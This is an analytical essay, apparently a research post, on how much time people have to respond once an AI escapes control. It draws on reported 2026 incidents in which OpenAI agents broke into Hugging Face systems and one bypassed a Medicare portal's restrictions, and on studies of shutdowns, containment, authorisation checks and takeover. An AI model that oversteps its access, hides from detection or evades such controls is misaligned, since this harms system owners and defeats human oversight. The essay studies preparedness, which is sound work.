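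Neither incident came close to any of the three thresholds. Hugging Face contained the agents by itself, so they were far from able to defeat everyone. The Medicare portal held no sensitive data, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Australia's deputy prime minister calling the impact "relatively minor". People also kept all their earlier options. Australia ordered a review, and OpenAI changed its procedures.

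The incidents do show that developers may be among the last to notice what their AIs have done, and that detection can depend on luck. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because the attack on Hugging Face prompted it to search its records of past activity. Without that attack, detection might have taken much longer than 55 days.

Two incidents are too few to establish a typical delay, and the figures leave out any incident that nobody has discovered. An AI that was trying to hide could take longer to catch. But companies can also learn to respond faster. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI will now alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and automatically pause the work if they don't resolve it. The pause would also remove most of the time spent deciding what to do, but only for problems that the monitoring recognises.

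### What counts as a warning?

Someone might date the first real warning of a much larger catastrophe to the summer of 2026, or might think no real warning has come yet. In his *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson asks how long before the point of no return people will get clear evidence of AI risk. By this he means evidence of a danger that could become existential as AI improves, such as misaligned AIs seeking power. He treats evidence that AI will transform the world separately, since people could have plenty of it and still see no danger.

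By this standard the Medicare breach is a weak warning. The agent bypassed the portal's restrictions to get statistics, which is bad behaviour but not obviously an attempt to gain power. A sceptic can call it an ordinary security failure. Someone more worried could reply that an agent which ignores restrictions to finish a small task may do the same in a large one. The two would disagree about whether the response window had opened, even if they agreed on all the facts.

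Davidson expects a fast takeoff, in which AI improves very quickly around human level, to leave people less time between the warning and the point of no return. He also expects fewer people to be paying attention. He measured takeoff by the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. Assuming that AI reaches the second point by 2100, he gave a 25% chance that the gap would be less than a year, 50% for less than three years and 80% for less than ten. He warned that these numbers were not robust, and when he wrote, he thought human-level AI was unlikely by 2030.

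Those figures cover the time between AI being able to do a fifth of cognitive tasks and being able to do all of them. They don't imply an even chance of having less than three years to respond, because a clear warning could come before the first milestone or long after it, and people could pass the point of no return before the second.

Davidson also estimated about a 15% chance that AI would still be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy when an AI capable of disempowering humanity arrived. In that case, a government that waited for a larger economic effect before taking the risk seriously might have no time to respond.

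### What emergency planners assume

Planners who start from the warning have found that few institutions know how they would respond to it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. In the example's terms, officials haven't agreed on what would count as month 0 or what would end their deliberations.

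Somani and colleagues add that containment may not work if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. Late detection can therefore use up time and also make the response less likely to succeed, even if people start it before the deadline.

Laws that require companies to report incidents could help detect them sooner, but The Future Society, a policy organisation, points out that "reporting is not response". It says the United States has no federal plan for responding when an AI system crosses a dangerous threshold. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's national emergency plan, by contrast, now names AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

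RAND has also rehearsed the decision itself. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise in which players took the roles of senior US national security officials. In the scenario, a massive cyberattack of unknown origin hits the country. About a week later, the players learn that it came from uncontrolled AI agents spreading through the world's computer networks.

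The players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, so they could not safely choose one until they knew who was responsible. By the time they found out, many thought the AI had spread so far that an effective response might be nearly impossible. They wanted a plan, written before any crisis, for finding infected systems and shutting them down.

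The week's delay was part of the game's design, so it is not evidence of how long attribution would take. OpenAI needed about the same time in July, but it had access to its own records, and the victim had already contained the attack.

Another RAND study begins at a later stage. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, assumes that a dangerous AI has spread around the world, or is about to, and that it threatens human well-being on a huge scale. He then examines what the United States could do quickly and alone:

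- It could detonate nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics with electromagnetic pulses. Covering a tenth of the world's land with strong pulses would take roughly 150 detonations. Other nuclear powers could mistake them for a first strike, and the AI might survive better than people did.
- It could try to shut down the internet. Disabling the central servers that match website names to numerical addresses might take about a day to stop most lookups, because other computers store copies. A capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
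- It could release specialised AI tools to compete with the rogue AI for computing power or to hunt it down. Nobody has built such tools, and they might themselves get out of control.

Vermeer concludes that none of these is likely to be reliable, that governments need to plan before a crisis, and that preventing the situation is paramount. His pessimism applies to an AI that is already nearly everywhere. He deliberately leaves out more local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, which could work against an AI that has not spread as widely.

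*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the definition of loss of control from the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which covers situations where regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". This includes situations before humanity's point of no return, when people can still attempt a recovery, and situations after it, when only work done earlier could have helped.

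Gruetzemacher describes a short period soon after an AI escapes when it is capable but still vulnerable, because it depends on computers and networks that people can identify and hasn't yet built backups. A fast response is most likely to work then. If the AI gets time to spread copies of itself, authorities may have to disrupt networks across whole countries, and eventually shut down power supplies that billions of people rely on.

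He also distinguishes containing an AI from removing the threat. An AI could leave dormant copies behind, and if people restored the networks too early, they could face the same threat again. A two-week shutdown therefore meets the deadline in the example only if people can keep the AI contained until they have removed it. Planners who leave out the time needed for removal will underestimate how long the systems must stay off.

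Apollo Research's report is less useful for estimating how long recovery stays possible. Stix and colleagues graphed 12 scenarios from the literature by severity and persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. But they used the same estimate of economic damage for both, so the graph can't distinguish a terrible event people could stop quickly from a milder one they could never stop.

Stix and colleagues also describe existential catastrophe as the point at which humanity loses control over its future "in an absolute sense", but their main example of the most severe kind of loss of control is extinction. Humanity could lose control years before it went extinct, so a planner who treated extinction as the end of any chance of recovery could set the deadline for responding far too late.

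### Prevention or response

Spending on prevention makes it less likely that an AI escapes and tries to take over. Spending on response makes it more likely that people stop one that does. In a simple model with invented figures, let p be the chance of an escape that leads to an attempt, and f the chance that the response fails. The risk of a takeover is then

p × f.

If p is 20% and f is 50%, the risk is 10%. A prevention programme that lowers p to 15% would reduce the risk to 7.5%. A prepared shutdown that halves f would reduce it to 5%, so if both cost the same, the shutdown is the better choice.

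Someone who treats the first escape as the end assumes that f is 100% and that nothing can change it. They would put the risk at 20%, expect prevention to lower it to 15%, and see no value in the shutdown. They would spend nothing on the period just after an escape, when Gruetzemacher thinks the AI is still vulnerable. In the attack on Hugging Face, agents got into another company's systems and people contained them, which contradicts this assumption.

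Counting all the time until extinction as time to act leads to a different mistake. In the month-by-month example, someone who thinks people have 36 months might put f at only 10%. The risk then looks like 2% instead of 10%, and neither programme seems urgent. This person may also favour a treaty that takes a year to negotiate and carry out, which looks feasible if the deadline is month 36 but can't be ready by month 10.

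The right balance between prevention and response changes as AI improves. If the first AI to escape is too weak to win, a good response may stop it, and people can learn from the failure. If it is already strong enough to defeat everyone, f is close to 100% regardless of preparation, and Vermeer's emphasis on prevention is correct. Preparing a response therefore helps mainly against AIs that have not yet gained a decisive strategic advantage.

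Safeguards may also delay an AI's decisive strategic advantage. Gruetzemacher recommends physical controls that no AI could override through software, so that people could still cut off its power. He hopes these controls would make recovery possible, though with heavy losses, in some cases where it would otherwise be impossible. They might also make an AI less willing to attempt a takeover, because it would be less sure of winning.

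Compulsory checks on what AIs do could help in a similar way. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents that make progress by testing ideas. In a purely digital setting, a highly intelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When ten of the steps required slow authorisation, it finished only 2.8 times as fast. In the example, such delays would make the events of month 10 happen later.

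The size of the effect depends on Luuk's assumptions. In his model, intelligence helps an agent choose which ideas to test but never shortens a test. The model also assumes that no agent can trick or bypass whoever gives the authorisation, though a misaligned AI with good political skills might do so. Luuk also accepts that digital work offers weaker protection than work that requires physical experiments, because an AI can run digital tests quickly.

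Faster responses leave less time to check whether the warning is real. Gruetzemacher compares automatic shutdowns to the rules that halt stock trading when prices collapse, and he thinks companies and governments could introduce them now with fairly little political difficulty. He doesn't generally recommend them for shutting down a whole country's power supply, since a false alarm could be a disaster. For decisions of that size, Chatham House, a British policy institute, suggests that international organisations could save time by preparing protocols they can activate without waiting for governments to reach a consensus.

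There is also a case for making these preparations even if no takeover happens. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent part of life as companies and governments rely more on AI agents. If so, backup systems and practised shutdowns would be useful many times, and people would learn whether they work before needing them against an AI that could take over.

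### What would an extra year buy?

Slowing AI development is another way to get more time. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for it in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and hopes it could provide "an extra year or two". How much that would help depends on which interval gets longer.

If developers slowed down after the warning in the month-by-month example, the AI might become unstoppable in month 22 instead of month 10. The four-month response could then start as late as month 18. The government that needed six months to decide would have 11 months to spare instead of being a month late. A longer window would also give people more chances to notice and correct smaller failures, which is Carlsmith's reason for worrying less about AIs that gain power over a long period.

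If developers slowed down before the warning, the warning and everything after it might come a year later. The response window would still be six months long, and the slow government would still miss its deadline by a month. The extra year would help only people who used it without waiting for a warning, perhaps to work on alignment or to build the two-week shutdown.

The delay could also come after the AI had become unstoppable, for instance if the robots it needed took longer to build. People would live a year longer but have no better chance of regaining control.

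All three delays move the catastrophe from month 36 to month 48, so someone who counted only the time until extinction would wrongly consider them equally good. The attack on Hugging Face left humanity's options intact, so a slowdown begun afterwards could still lengthen the first interval. Someone who mistook the first escape for the end might have seen no point in slowing down after July 2026.

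To give the government more time, a slowdown would have to include whichever developer was going to build the dangerous AI. If only the most careful companies slowed down, and a rival's system became unstoppable in month 10, the government would still have to start by month 6.
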